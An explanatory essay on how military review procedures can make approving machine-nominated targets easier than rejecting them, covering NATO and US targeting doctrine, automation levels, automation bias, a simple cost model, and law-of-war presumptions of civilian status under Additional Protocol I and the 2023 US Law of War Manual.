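# Asymmetric procedures for approving and rejecting machine-nominated targets

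## What happens between a machine's nomination and a strike?

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to act against and with what means. Staff collect information, propose people and places to attack, check the proposals and pass them to a commander with the authority to approve them. Software now does part of this work, including proposing some of the targets. A machine-nominated target is a person, object or place that software proposes for attack and that no human has yet approved. Its reviewers are the analysts, lawyers and commanders who can approve it, reject it or send it back. Their procedure is asymmetric when approval requires more steps, time, writing or proof than rejection, or the reverse.

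Most of the software in question is for decision support. It gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) distinguishes these systems from AI inside weapons, and divides them into those that process intelligence and those that nominate targets. The distinction between decision support and weapons matters for policy because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that generates target recommendations.

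Three systems recur in the public record. Lavender, an Israeli system, marks people in Gaza as possible members of Hamas, according to press reports that Elliott examined in *Expedient or Reckless?* (April 2024). The Israel Defense Forces call it only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Gospel does similar work for buildings. Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, turns satellite images, drone footage and other data into a prioritised list of targets for a commander, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* (March 2026).

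*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an American army corps using Maven in 2022 used 20 people to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The study opens with an assurance that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, posted during the war with Iran: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Such a decision can take very different forms, which are easiest to see by following one building through the process.

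### One building, from score to strike

A machine might nominate a two-storey building in a contested town, with a general store at street level. NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine of November 2021, sets out the stages the building should then go through, and *JP 3-60* (2018), its American equivalent, adds some detail. Both describe what a staff is supposed to do, but not how closely staffs follow the procedure under pressure. At each stage a reviewer can approve the target, reject it or do nothing. The default is what happens to the target if the reviewer does nothing, and readers mostly have to infer it from the way targets move between lists.

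Software first picks out a building, perhaps because phones linked to known fighters keep appearing there and a drone has filmed crates going in at night. Noah Sylvia describes an air-targeting cycle in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He explains that such a model would give a likelihood rather than a yes or no, and that the Israeli forces probably set a threshold for what warrants a strike. If a building scored 80 per cent, an analyst would see it with a threshold of 75, but nobody would with a threshold of 85. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides in advance which scores are high enough to reach an analyst.

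An analyst who takes the score seriously nominates the building and opens a target folder, which holds the evidence for what the building is. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* gives the example of evidence that a building is an insurgent group's weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. NATO asks for five basics: identification, location, function, significance and a description. After enough work on the folder, the building goes onto a list of candidate targets. If the analyst rejects the building or never gets round to deciding, it stays in the database with the many other known places.

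The next step is vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate. For the store, this means checking whether the crates hold weapons and whether the phones belong to fighters or to fighters' cousins who shop there. NATO leaves what it calls vetting to its member states, but its own intelligence staff carry out a similar "quality control". In American doctrine, vetting is optional. Commanders request it from the intelligence agencies for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken description or of mixed civilian and military use, because checking every target would overwhelm the agencies. A building for which nobody requests vetting moves to the next stage without it. When the agencies do vet a target, their findings are advisory. If they warn that the building may be only a store, the commander still has the authority to strike it.

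Validation determines whether striking the store would serve the commander's aims, and whether the law and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use weapons) allow it. In NATO, a board decides, chaired by the commander of the joint task force or a delegate and supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. If the board approves the store, it goes on the joint target list. If the board approves it with restrictions, it goes on a restricted list, and the doctrine requires a further written statement of exactly what is forbidden, for how long, and who may lift the restriction. If the board rejects the store, it stays off both lists and may be added to the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. If the board never reviews the file, the store remains a candidate, so up to this point inaction protects it.

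Specialists disagree about how separate the staff for these two checks should be. Elliott, a war-crimes researcher, wants a firewall between intelligence and operations so that the people who choose the bomb do not also choose the victim. Cox, a former American military lawyer, called this misguided in a reply posted under Elliott's article. He argued that the two staffs work closely together for good reason, and that separating them would lead to missed targets and put civilians in more danger. NATO's arrangement fully matches neither view. Intelligence staff lead the accuracy check and operations staff lead validation, but both sit on the same board, and NATO's definition of validation also covers the credibility of the sources.

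Lawyers should be involved throughout. A NATO legal adviser reviews targets from the beginning and can ask for more intelligence, so a target can be sent back as well as approved or rejected. The Israeli academic Tal Mimran, whom Elliott cites, claims that Israeli lawyers and commanders sometimes return machine-proposed targets. But the adviser only advises, and does not see every file. Cox, a veteran of thousands of such reviews, described legal review of every file as a best practice that a large war can make impossible. Cox also recalled several occasions when a lawyer's objection had averted civilian deaths, so skipping this review removes a real safeguard.

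Certified analysts meanwhile estimate the civilian harm. They consider who else lives in the building and how using a different weapon or striking at a different hour would change the estimate. If the expected harm exceeds what the commander has authority to accept, the decision passes to someone with more authority, who can still approve the strike.

The next step is approval. In the American version, the commander approves, rejects or modifies a draft list, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the air planning cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets at once. A single approval can cover the store and several hundred other places, while rejecting the store alone means singling it out. A commander can go through the list line by line, but the form of the decision makes it easier not to. NATO's paperwork is more even-handed, since it calls for formal records of the decision-making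 and the legal advice whether the commander approves or rejects a target.

NATO defines the approved list as a formal order to engage. Once the list is approved, the attack on the store goes ahead unless someone stops it, whereas before approval the store would have been left standing if nobody acted.

The last check belongs to the commander running the attack and the crew carrying it out. They still need positive identification, meaning the required degree of certainty that the target is lawful. Under NATO doctrine, they should cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the crew sees families queuing outside the store, it can call the attack off, but if the shutters are down and the street is empty, the order stands because the crew has learned nothing new about what is inside and nothing has "become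 apparent".

### Days for some targets, minutes for others

The store has been through the longer form of review. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) describes deliberate targeting as work on targets that staff identify and locate during planning, often days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which emerge during operations or within 24 hours of the attack.

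The planned version takes 72 hours for American aircraft. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco break this down into 12 hours for objectives and guidance, 24 for developing and nominating targets, 30 for matching them to weapons and aircraft, and 6 for writing the orders, with some overlap. Staff spread the 24 hours over the whole list of targets rather than a single building.

If the weapons are instead in a van outside the store with its engine running, reviewers may have only minutes. Under American doctrine the same general standards apply, but staff can describe the target in less detail, and a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can find, identify and attack it after a much shorter approval. By Cox's account, only planned strikes require a formal estimate of civilian harm. For a fleeting target, someone working outside the calm of an operations centre makes a shortened estimate, and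 an attack in defence of troops requires none, although the law of war applies in all three cases. Sylvia adds that rules of engagement are often looser for fleeting targets. Outsiders cannot easily check the detailed rules, because the American manual that contains them, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

American doctrine allows for doubt about the van. If the crew or the staff conclude that it is not a target, they discard it or enter it on the no-strike list. If they cannot tell, they keep looking. Under the doctrine, then, a shortage of time does not turn doubt into approval. In practice, the van may drive away while they look, so delaying a decision is much riskier than it was with the store.

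A high rate of strikes does not by itself prove that review was hasty. Tech Brew reported that Maven helped to pick and prioritise around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran, or one about every 90 seconds. Tollast and colleagues attribute strikes on that scale to decades of accumulated data, and note that Israel "banks" targets ahead of a conflict. Reviewers may have examined a banked target with great care but a year before the strike, and civilians may since have replaced the fighters there.

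### Two errors, and who has to prove what

Review can lead to a wrongful strike, which hits something that was not a valid target, or a missed target, which is a valid one that the reviewers refused. As examples of wrongful strikes, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. If reviewers refuse a valid target such as a rocket store, the rockets survive and someone can fire them the following week. Delay can do similar damage. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two authors watched General Tommy Franks grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that had suddenly become priorities.

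Which of these errors a procedure risks depends largely on how it handles doubt, which lawyers describe in terms of presumptions, burdens and standards. A presumption is a conclusion that reviewers must adopt until enough information displaces it. Under NATO's doctrine, for example, an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as the store, is presumed in case of doubt to make no contribution to military action. The burden of persuasion is one side's duty to displace the presumption, and the standard of proof is how certain that side must be. A default differs from all three and can conflict with them. The law may presume that the store is civilian, yet an aircraft may be sent to it under an approved list because nobody objected.

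Which buildings an army strikes depends heavily on whether the file must prove military use or civilian use. In a hypothetical case, software nominates 100 buildings, of which 90 are weapons stores and 10 are not. The files prove military use for 70 of the 90 and civilian use for 4 of the 10, and are inconclusive for the other 26. An army that strikes only where the file proves military use hits 70 weapons stores and misses 20. An army that strikes unless the file proves civilian use hits all 90 weapons stores, but also 6 buildings that never held any weapons.

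The usual official formulas do not distinguish between these two armies, one of which requires proof to strike and the other proof to stop a strike. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several of these formulas, including Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Either army could adopt both phrases without changing anything it does, and either can truthfully say that a human approves every target. When software nominates the targets, which of the two armies does a given review procedure resemble?

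## How can a procedure make approving easier than rejecting?

Making a target harder to reject than to approve has much the same effect as a written rule to strike unless the file proves civilian use. An army can do this through forms, deadlines and reporting lines that all look like ordinary administration. An analyst who doubts that a general store is a weapons cache then faces extra work only if they act on the doubt.

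### Seven forms of asymmetry

The simplest way is to require fewer steps for approving. Suppose an analyst can approve the store with one click, but rejecting it requires choosing a reason from a menu, confirming the decision, and asking a colleague to agree. The extra steps may have a sensible purpose, such as catching a mistaken click, but nothing would catch a mistaken click on "approve".

A procedure may also require written reasons only for a rejection. The analyst initials an approval, but has to write a paragraph to reject, explaining why the phones in the building do not point to fighters. NATO's otherwise balanced paperwork has a mild version of this imbalance, because it requires an extra statement for a restricted target, so a cautious approval takes more writing than a plain one.

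The evidence given to the analyst can favor approval. The file on the store includes phone records and drone pictures of the crates, because those led the software to nominate it, but not the store's opening hours or the number of people who live upstairs. The analyst already has the evidence for approving the target, but has to request another drone flight or find someone who knows the street to make a case for rejecting it.

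Some procedures require refusals to go to a superior. The analyst could approve the store alone, but would have to telephone a colonel to reject it. *The Ultimate Lawyer Is the Commander*, an article on the Ukrainian site Hvylya that recounts reporting by The Economist, describes American military lawyers in a related position. It quotes a former American commander, who says a lawyer tells the person in charge, "You can do that, but here are the consequences." The lawyer's objection does not stop a strike unless the commander accepts it.

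A procedure may treat silence as approval. If the store goes onto tonight's strike list at six o'clock unless someone objects, an analyst who is busy with another file at six has in effect approved it.

Approval ends the process, but a refused target may also return to the queue. The analyst rejects the store on Monday, the phones appear there again on Tuesday, the software nominates it again, and a different analyst gets a file with no mention of Monday's refusal. If each analyst catches an invalid target 80 per cent of the time, and their judgements are independent, the chance that three in a row refuse it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. One good reason to let targets come back is that fighters may move into a building on Tuesday. But the second analyst needs to know what has changed since Monday, and cannot find out without a record of the refusal.

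Lastly, an organisation may record each refusal but not each approval. A commander can look up who rejected the store if someone later fires rockets from it. But if the store was approved and turns out to have sold only groceries, the only record of the approval may be one signature on a list of several hundred targets. Refusals can attract attention in civilian offices too. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Polish job centres, where from 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that set how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

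### Consent, exception and the levels of automation

Engineers who divide work between people and machines use a scale that shows where silence starts to count as consent. It goes back to research in the 1970s, including Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The usual version has ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its program determines that it should. At level 10 it acts without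 involving anyone.

For a target under review, the important boundary lies between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, nothing happens without the reviewer's approval, which aviation researchers call management by consent. At level 6, the action goes ahead unless the reviewer rejects it, which they call management by exception. A reviewer who doesn't respond therefore spares the store at level 5 but allows it to be bombed at level 6. The Airbus A320, for example, uses management by consent for a programmed descent from cruising altitude, which it will not begin until a pilot enables it. For much of the rest of a flight, a modern flight computer works by exception, following its instructions unless the pilots change them.

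The scale describes machines that can act, but nomination software cannot carry out a strike. On its own, software that recommends a target is at about level 4. The procedure around it can work like level 6 if staff treat each recommendation as approved unless an analyst objects by a deadline. The software is the same in both cases, so an army can truthfully call it decision support while running the review by exception. One target can also go through both arrangements. Under NATO's procedure, the store is reviewed by consent until the commander approves the list, and by exception afterwards.

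Management by exception is old advice to factory managers. In 1911 Frederick Taylor recommended that a manager see only condensed reports in which an assistant had already pointed out the especially good and bad results. The idea later spread to the control of machines. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods examined how it might work in air traffic control, under a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes and have controllers step in only when something went wrong. They taught the new rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, and had them resolve simulated incidents together, including radio failures, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

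The controllers were in a double bind. Intervening early held up traffic, which made it hard to justify, and added to their workload. If they waited, they had to take over a situation that might already be getting worse. Having a computer raise the alarm did not solve this, because someone still had to choose the threshold, and the alarm usually came too early or too late. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors frequently let faults grow because they could not tell how their actions would interfere with the machine's corrections.

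An analyst who could only veto the store as a target would probably face a similar problem. On Monday the analyst has only a hunch, which is hard to defend as a reason for holding up a list of targets. By Wednesday a drone may have filmed children carrying bread out of the door, but the aircraft is already on its way. The analyst may also assume that someone later in the process will notice the children. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, something odd in the process itself, from an exception, a judgement that the people or machines in charge are not handling it well. A reviewer who works by exception has to make both judgements, and the second is difficult for someone who cannot see what the crew sees.

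Even when a procedure requires a person's approval, that person may approve a proposal without understanding it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents each while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a conflict: either the instruction had incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse what the machine proposed, but they often failed to notice the conflict, especially when short of time, and so let the action through. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

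Consent is a limited safeguard for targeting because a reviewer can misunderstand what they are approving. A reviewer may know that the software has linked some phones to a building, but not that it has also treated everyone who sleeps there as a fighter. The procedure would stop the strike if the reviewer said nothing, but not if the reviewer approved it without knowing this.

### Rules on paper, workload and screens

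Some of these asymmetries are formal rules about who must sign, who must write, and what happens at the deadline, which an outsider could find by reading the procedure. Others come from workload or screen design, and might disappear if the same reviewer had more time or a better display. Even if the rules treat approval and rejection equally, one can still be easier than the other in practice. The Polish advisers, for example, could formally override the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Where a local manager banned overrides, that informal rule contradicted the official one.

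Output targets can also make approving easier than rejecting. The European Union paper gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian system that compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review. No rule forbade staff to stop a wrong notice, but they fell behind on their targets if they took the time to review one.

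A procedure can also favour rejection on paper but approval in practice. Drake, in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), recounts the American attack on the hospital in Kunduz. The gunship had taken off early without a no-strike list on board, and its coordinates led to an empty field, so the crew searched by eye for a building that looked right. Senior officers were supposed to check the new coordinates against their own no-strike list before confirming them, but they did not. Troops on the ground also confirmed the location without seeing the building. No software nominated the hospital, so this was not a machine error. But approval officially required one more step than rejection, and because nothing prevented the officers from skipping that step, approving was the quickest response.

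The attack, which killed 42 people, also shows how hard it can be to reverse the default once firing has begun. It started at 2:08 in the morning. By 2:20 the air base at Bagram had been told that the building was a hospital, but another 17 minutes passed before anyone recognised the mistake, and by then the gunship had left.

Workload affects attention as well as time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An analyst answering radio calls while a list of nominations scrolls past is in roughly that position. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes automation bias, or excessive reliance on AI systems, as a significant challenge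 for military operations in particular.

Screens can favour approval by highlighting its button or by putting the evidence against a strike behind two menus. Even a display intended to help reviewers think can have this effect. The European Union paper describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, some of which came with a machine's recommendation. The clinicians chose less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation. A simple explanation of why the store is a weapons cache might do similar harm, though choosing a drug for a patient in a written case is very different from choosing a target.

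Problems caused by rules and problems caused by working conditions need different fixes. An army can abolish a one-sided form with a memo, but to relieve an overloaded analyst it must find more analysts or accept fewer nominations. The distinction also limits what outsiders can conclude from doctrine, which lists the signatures a strike needs but not how many files an analyst had to review on a given night.

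### How much does an extra burden matter?

A small model can put numbers on this. Let q be the chance that a target is invalid, W the cost of a wrongful strike, M the cost of a missed target, and k the extra effort of refusing. An approval does harm only if the target is invalid, so its expected cost is qW. A refusal does harm only if the target is valid, which has a chance of 1 − q, and it takes the extra effort either way, so its expected cost is (1 − q)M + k. A reviewer who prefers the lower cost refuses only if qW is greater than (1 − q)M + k, which rearranges to:

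q > (M + k) / (W + M)

Suppose a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, so W = 9 and M = 1. If refusing takes no extra effort, the threshold is 1/10, and the reviewer refuses any target with more than a 10 per cent chance of being invalid. If refusing takes extra effort, with k = 2, the threshold rises to 3/10. The reviewer cares as much about wrongful strikes as before, but now approves a strike on a building with a 20 per cent chance of being only a general store.

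If the reviewer approves 100 such buildings, 20 of the strikes are wrongful, a loss of 180. If the reviewer rejects all 100, 80 targets are missed, a loss of 80, and the reviewer also spends 200 in effort. Approving them all therefore saves the reviewer 200 in effort but leaves everyone else 100 worse off.

An equal burden on approval restores the 10 per cent threshold, because the two burdens cancel out. An army can therefore require a lot of paperwork without tilting the decision, as long as it requires the same amount for approval and refusal. If k reaches 9 and approval takes no extra effort, the threshold rises to 100 per cent, and the reviewer has no reason to refuse even a target that is certainly a bakery. With these numbers, an extra burden of only 1 on approval, and none on refusal, lowers the threshold to zero, so the reviewer refuses whenever there is any doubt.

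The model depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. The reviewer has to know q or have a fair estimate of it. The reviewer can only approve or reject, although real reviewers can also send a target back for more work. Every wrongful strike counts as equally bad, whether the building is an empty shed or a full block of flats, and a correct decision has no downside beyond the effort. The model also gives that effort no benefit, although having to write down reasons might make a reviewer think harder and estimate q more accurately.

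The strangest assumption is that a reviewer weighs paperwork on the same scale as deaths. Setting k at 2 makes a refusal form twice as bad as leaving a real weapons store standing. No army would endorse that weighting, but a tired analyst who has to fill in the form tonight and never hears what happened to the building might act on something like it. For the same reason, W and M must also measure how bad the outcomes seem to the reviewer. The European Union paper notes that operators may leave a system's output unchanged because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves correct. If that fear raises M from 1 to 3, the threshold rises from 10 to 25 per cent, even without an extra form. Experiments are needed to show whether people respond to these pressures, and the law may require a different threshold from the one that suits the reviewer.

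### More nominations than anyone can examine

In the model, a reviewer considers every target. But software can produce more nominations than the staff have time to read, and most cases then get the default outcome.

In a hypothetical example, a machine nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are invalid. The analysts have time to examine 200, which they pick at random, so about 20 of those should be invalid. They catch 80 per cent of the invalid targets they examine, or 16, and miss 4. They never reject a valid target. They don't examine the other 800 nominations, of which 80 are invalid and 720 valid.

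| | Unexamined targets proceed | Unexamined targets do not proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid targets approved | 84 | 4 |
| Valid targets approved | 900 | 180 |
| Valid targets not approved | 0 | 720 |
| Invalid share of approved targets | 8.5% | 2.2% |

The analysts are equally skilled and busy in both columns. More skilled analysts would change little in the first, where even perfect ones would let 80 invalid targets through because nobody opened those files. The analysts in that column refused only 16 of 1,000 nominations, so an official could report that human review had upheld 98.4 per cent of the machine's proposals, even though only 90 per cent were valid.

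The second column is not obviously better, since it includes 720 missed valid targets. If a wrongful strike is again nine times as bad as a missed target, the two columns are equally bad. The first column's 84 wrongful strikes count for 84 × 9 = 756, and the second column's 4 wrongful strikes and 720 missed targets count for 4 × 9 + 720 = 756. The totals match because one in ten of the unexamined targets is invalid, which is the threshold at which those weights make a reviewer indifferent. If more than a tenth were invalid, or if a wrongful strike were more than nine times as bad, holding the unexamined targets back would be better.

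That comparison also counts every held target as lost. A building will often still be there next week, when an analyst may have time for it, so the table overstates the loss from holding it back. The table is about right for a van with its engine running, which may soon leave.

### Procedures that favour refusal

Procedures can also make rejecting easier than approving. For example, a crew can call off an approved attack, and a high estimate of civilian harm can mean that a more senior commander must make an approval but not a refusal. NATO doctrine also requires a gender adviser, who advises on how operations affect women and men differently, to review targets before validation. The United States entered a formal reservation against that step and limits review to intelligence staff, operations staff and lawyers.

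NATO's rules for the no-strike list require whoever wants to strike a protected place to find the evidence for doing so. There must be sufficient intelligence that the enemy is using the place in a way that contradicts its original function, and that function must have ceased. Under this wording, a hospital that houses a command post but still treats patients keeps its protection. The United States rejected the wording, arguing that an enemy could shield a military objective by placing it beside a working hospital. This risk is a real drawback of making approval hard.

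The clearest case of a procedure that favors refusal is the "red card" in coalition air campaigns. In American-led campaigns of recent decades, a central headquarters assigned targets to aircraft from different countries. A country that contributed aircraft also sent a red card holder, supported by legal and intelligence experts, who had to approve a target before that country's aircraft could strike it. The holder's job was to keep the country within its own mandate, which might be narrower than the coalition's. The headquarters could not overrule a refusal, and the aircraft could not attack if the holder did nothing. NATO removed its references to the red card holder from the 2021 edition of its targeting doctrine, but that edition still has a section on national approvals.

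A red card binds only the country that plays it. If one country declines to bomb the store, the headquarters may be able to offer the target to a second country, and then to a third. Each national team works by consent, but across the coalition one approval is enough, much as it is for a refused target that returns to the queue. The second team may never learn why the first refused.

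## What does the law presume when a target's status is in doubt?

Any national team that considers bombing the store may find that its evidence doesn't settle the store's status. The law of war has rules for that situation, and they favour refusal. The main written ones are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs attacks in wars between states. Governments have disagreed since then about how much doubt rules out a strike, and the United States changed its official position in 2023.

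### Doubt before an attack and error during one

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, attackers must consider anyone whose status is in doubt to be a civilian. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If it is in doubt whether such an object is contributing to military action, attackers must presume that it is not. NATO's doctrine applies this presumption to the store.

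Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, interpret the rule on objects in Article 52(3) narrowly in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023), published on the blog Articles of War. On their reading, it excludes things that do not serve civilians alone, such as means of transport and communication facilities. It also covers only doubts about how an object is used, not about its location or intended purpose. The general store therefore benefits from the rule if an analyst cannot tell whether the crates hold rifles, but not if the doubt is whether fighters plan to move in next week. The van outside does not benefit, although its driver still benefits from Article 50(1).

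Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Reviewers must therefore look for more evidence, while the doubt rules determine what happens when no more is available. An analyst who honestly believes the store is a weapons cache could still breach this duty by declining to send an available drone over the street at noon.

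Article 57(2)(b) matters most once an attack is under way. Like NATO's rule for crews, it requires attackers to call off the attack if it "becomes apparent" that they are wrong about the target, including any special protection it has, or about the civilian harm. This threshold is higher than doubt. An uncertain analyst must leave the store alone, but this article requires a crew already flying with an approved order to halt only when the mistake is plain. The treaty thus partly makes the switch from consent to exception that NATO's procedure makes when a commander approves the list. The switch is only partial because Article 50(1) still applies during an attack, so a pilot who cannot tell whether the people in the street are fighters must treat them as civilians.

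### What members and non-members have said

About 175 states, including Britain and France, have joined the Protocol, but the United States and Israel have not. Its articles bind non-members only where they match customary law, meaning rules that states follow consistently and accept as legally binding. Nasu and Watts say it is unsettled whether the doubt rules are customary law. They note that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) left the presumption out of the formal rules in its study of customary law, though the study's commentary gives it some support. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, concludes in *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023) that the rule on objects is customary.

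Britain made declarations when it joined, which the ICRC published in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998). In the British view, Article 50(1) applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or "preserve his military situation". France made a similar statement when it joined in 2001, which appears in the ICRC's *Statement at the Diplomatic Conference*. France said the article cannot oblige commanders to take a decision incompatible with the safety of their troops or with holding their position. A report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament, criticised the draft French declarations for tending to put soldiers' safety before that of civilians.

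Both governments attached these conditions to the article on people but made no matching statement about doubt over objects, so on paper, when status is in doubt, a shop has firmer protection than a person.

Britain and France also narrowed the duty to cancel. Britain limits it to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. France requires only "normal measures", based on the information available to whoever decided to launch. On the British view, an analyst who cannot contact the crew is not in breach, even after learning at the last minute that the store sells only groceries. Whether the analyst can contact the crew depends on how the army has set up its procedure.

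American objections go back to the conference that drafted the treaty. Nasu and Watts cite the American delegation's warning that a soldier whose life was at risk could not be expected to grant a doubtful object immunity from attack. W. Hays Parks, a Pentagon lawyer who contributed to drafts of the later American manual, complained that the presumption "shifts the burden entirely onto a force engaged in offensive operations". He describes the effect of a presumption fairly, and the dispute is over whether attackers should carry that burden.

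Israel, as a non-member, attached no declaration, and its official view of the doubt rules is hard to find. The Jerusalem Post gave a second-hand account of how the army would defend an attack on people it had presumed to be Hamas naval commandos. It would argue that doubt is common in war and that attackers in urban fighting very rarely know with scientific accuracy who the target is. It would add that it might have had more reason to wait in peacetime, but that in a full-scale war it could not risk letting the suspects scatter. This argument resembles the British and French exceptions for a commander's military position, except that the danger here was losing a target.

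### The American Manual before and after July 2023

The Pentagon sets out its reading of the law in the *Law of War Manual*, which its general counsel's office first issued in 2015. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, compares the old and new texts. According to the old text, "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" under customary law. The drafters reasoned that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to stop separating military sites from civilian ones. The old text still barred attacks on merely hypothetical or speculative grounds, so an analyst with no evidence about the store could not have approved it as a target.

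Scholars criticized this passage for years. Michael Schmitt objected to it in 2016 with Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, and returned to the subject in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023). In March 2022 the Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, promised Congress a review, and on 31 July 2023 the department published the opposite rule.

Commanders and other decision-makers now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. To overcome this presumption, they need "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is military, based on information assessed in good faith. There is no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources reasonably available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military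 advantage. Speculation is not enough, so being a man of military age does not make someone a target. But a commander who meets these conditions and takes feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt".

A new section lists possible precautions. For the store, staff might test the reliability of the phone data, check the address against no-strike lists, or get drone footage of the building. If commanders approved the target months ago, as can happen with "banked" targets, they might check whether the enemy still uses it. The duty is to take "feasible precautions", whereas the Protocol requires everything feasible. Critics in Congress had asked for "all feasible precautions", but the Pentagon left out the word "all".

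Loren Voss compares the two versions in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (2023). Under the old text, a building had no presumed status. It is now presumed civilian, but a commander still has to find that it is military. Voss thinks the evidence needed should in theory be the same, but expects the new presumption to protect civilians better by changing how people handle doubt, which is a psychological claim that the manual's wording cannot establish.

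The American text and the Protocol still lead to different results for the 26 buildings with inconclusive files among the hypothetical 100. If the buildings are normally civilian and real doubt remains about their use, an army applying Article 52(3) spares all 26. Under the Manual, a commander may strike any of them that the commander honestly and reasonably believes to be military. Two commanders could both begin from a presumption of civilian status, yet one who finds thin evidence persuasive could strike all 26 while a more cautious one could spare them all.

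There is no public sign that the Pentagon has changed the passage since 2023, but it has started a wider review of its legal system. Defense One (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a standing panel, to be convened by the general counsel, whose office also issues the Manual. The panel's reports are meant to cut "unnecessary bureaucracy" and to support legal advice that enables "decisive action". Hegseth's memo also calls the role of military lawyers essential. The published account does not mention the presumption.

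### Was it wise to call it a presumption?

In *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, published on Just Security, Krass presented the change as a "legal duty" and offered reassurance that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance". Boothby summarises further reasons from Michael Meier, an Army adviser on the law of war, who says the new text corrects a misstatement of the law, clarifies the Pentagon's view of customary law, brings the United States closer to its allies and reflects what American forces already do.

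A treaty on mines and booby traps that the United States ratified in 1999 supports part of this case, because it repeats the Protocol's wording on doubtful objects. The letter submitting it to the Senate described the treaty's ban on indiscriminate use as already part of customary law for all weapons. But as Voss concedes, the letter did not mention the presumption, and the treaty's wording covers only objects.

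Nasu and Watts think "presumption" is the wrong word for people. The drafters of Article 50(1) replaced "presumed" with "considered" to avoid confusion with the rule that certain captured fighters are presumed to be prisoners of war until a tribunal decides. Several delegations also wanted language that a soldier could understand. The change makes little difference to an analyst, because under either verb a person whose status remains in doubt may not be attacked. "Considered" may be the stricter word, since it doesn't imply that the status can be rebutted.

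Their complaint about scope is stronger. The Protocol's rules apply once doubt arises, but the Manual presumes that every target is civilian, even an obvious tank. Nasu and Watts fear that this will make soldiers hesitate and expose them to accusations of unlawful killing, though seeing the tank from a distance is enough to rebut the presumption. The Manual's broader scope also complicates Meier's point about allies, because Britain's rule applies only when there is substantial doubt. But the Manual is more lenient about when soldiers may attack, since it permits an attack when some doubt remains.

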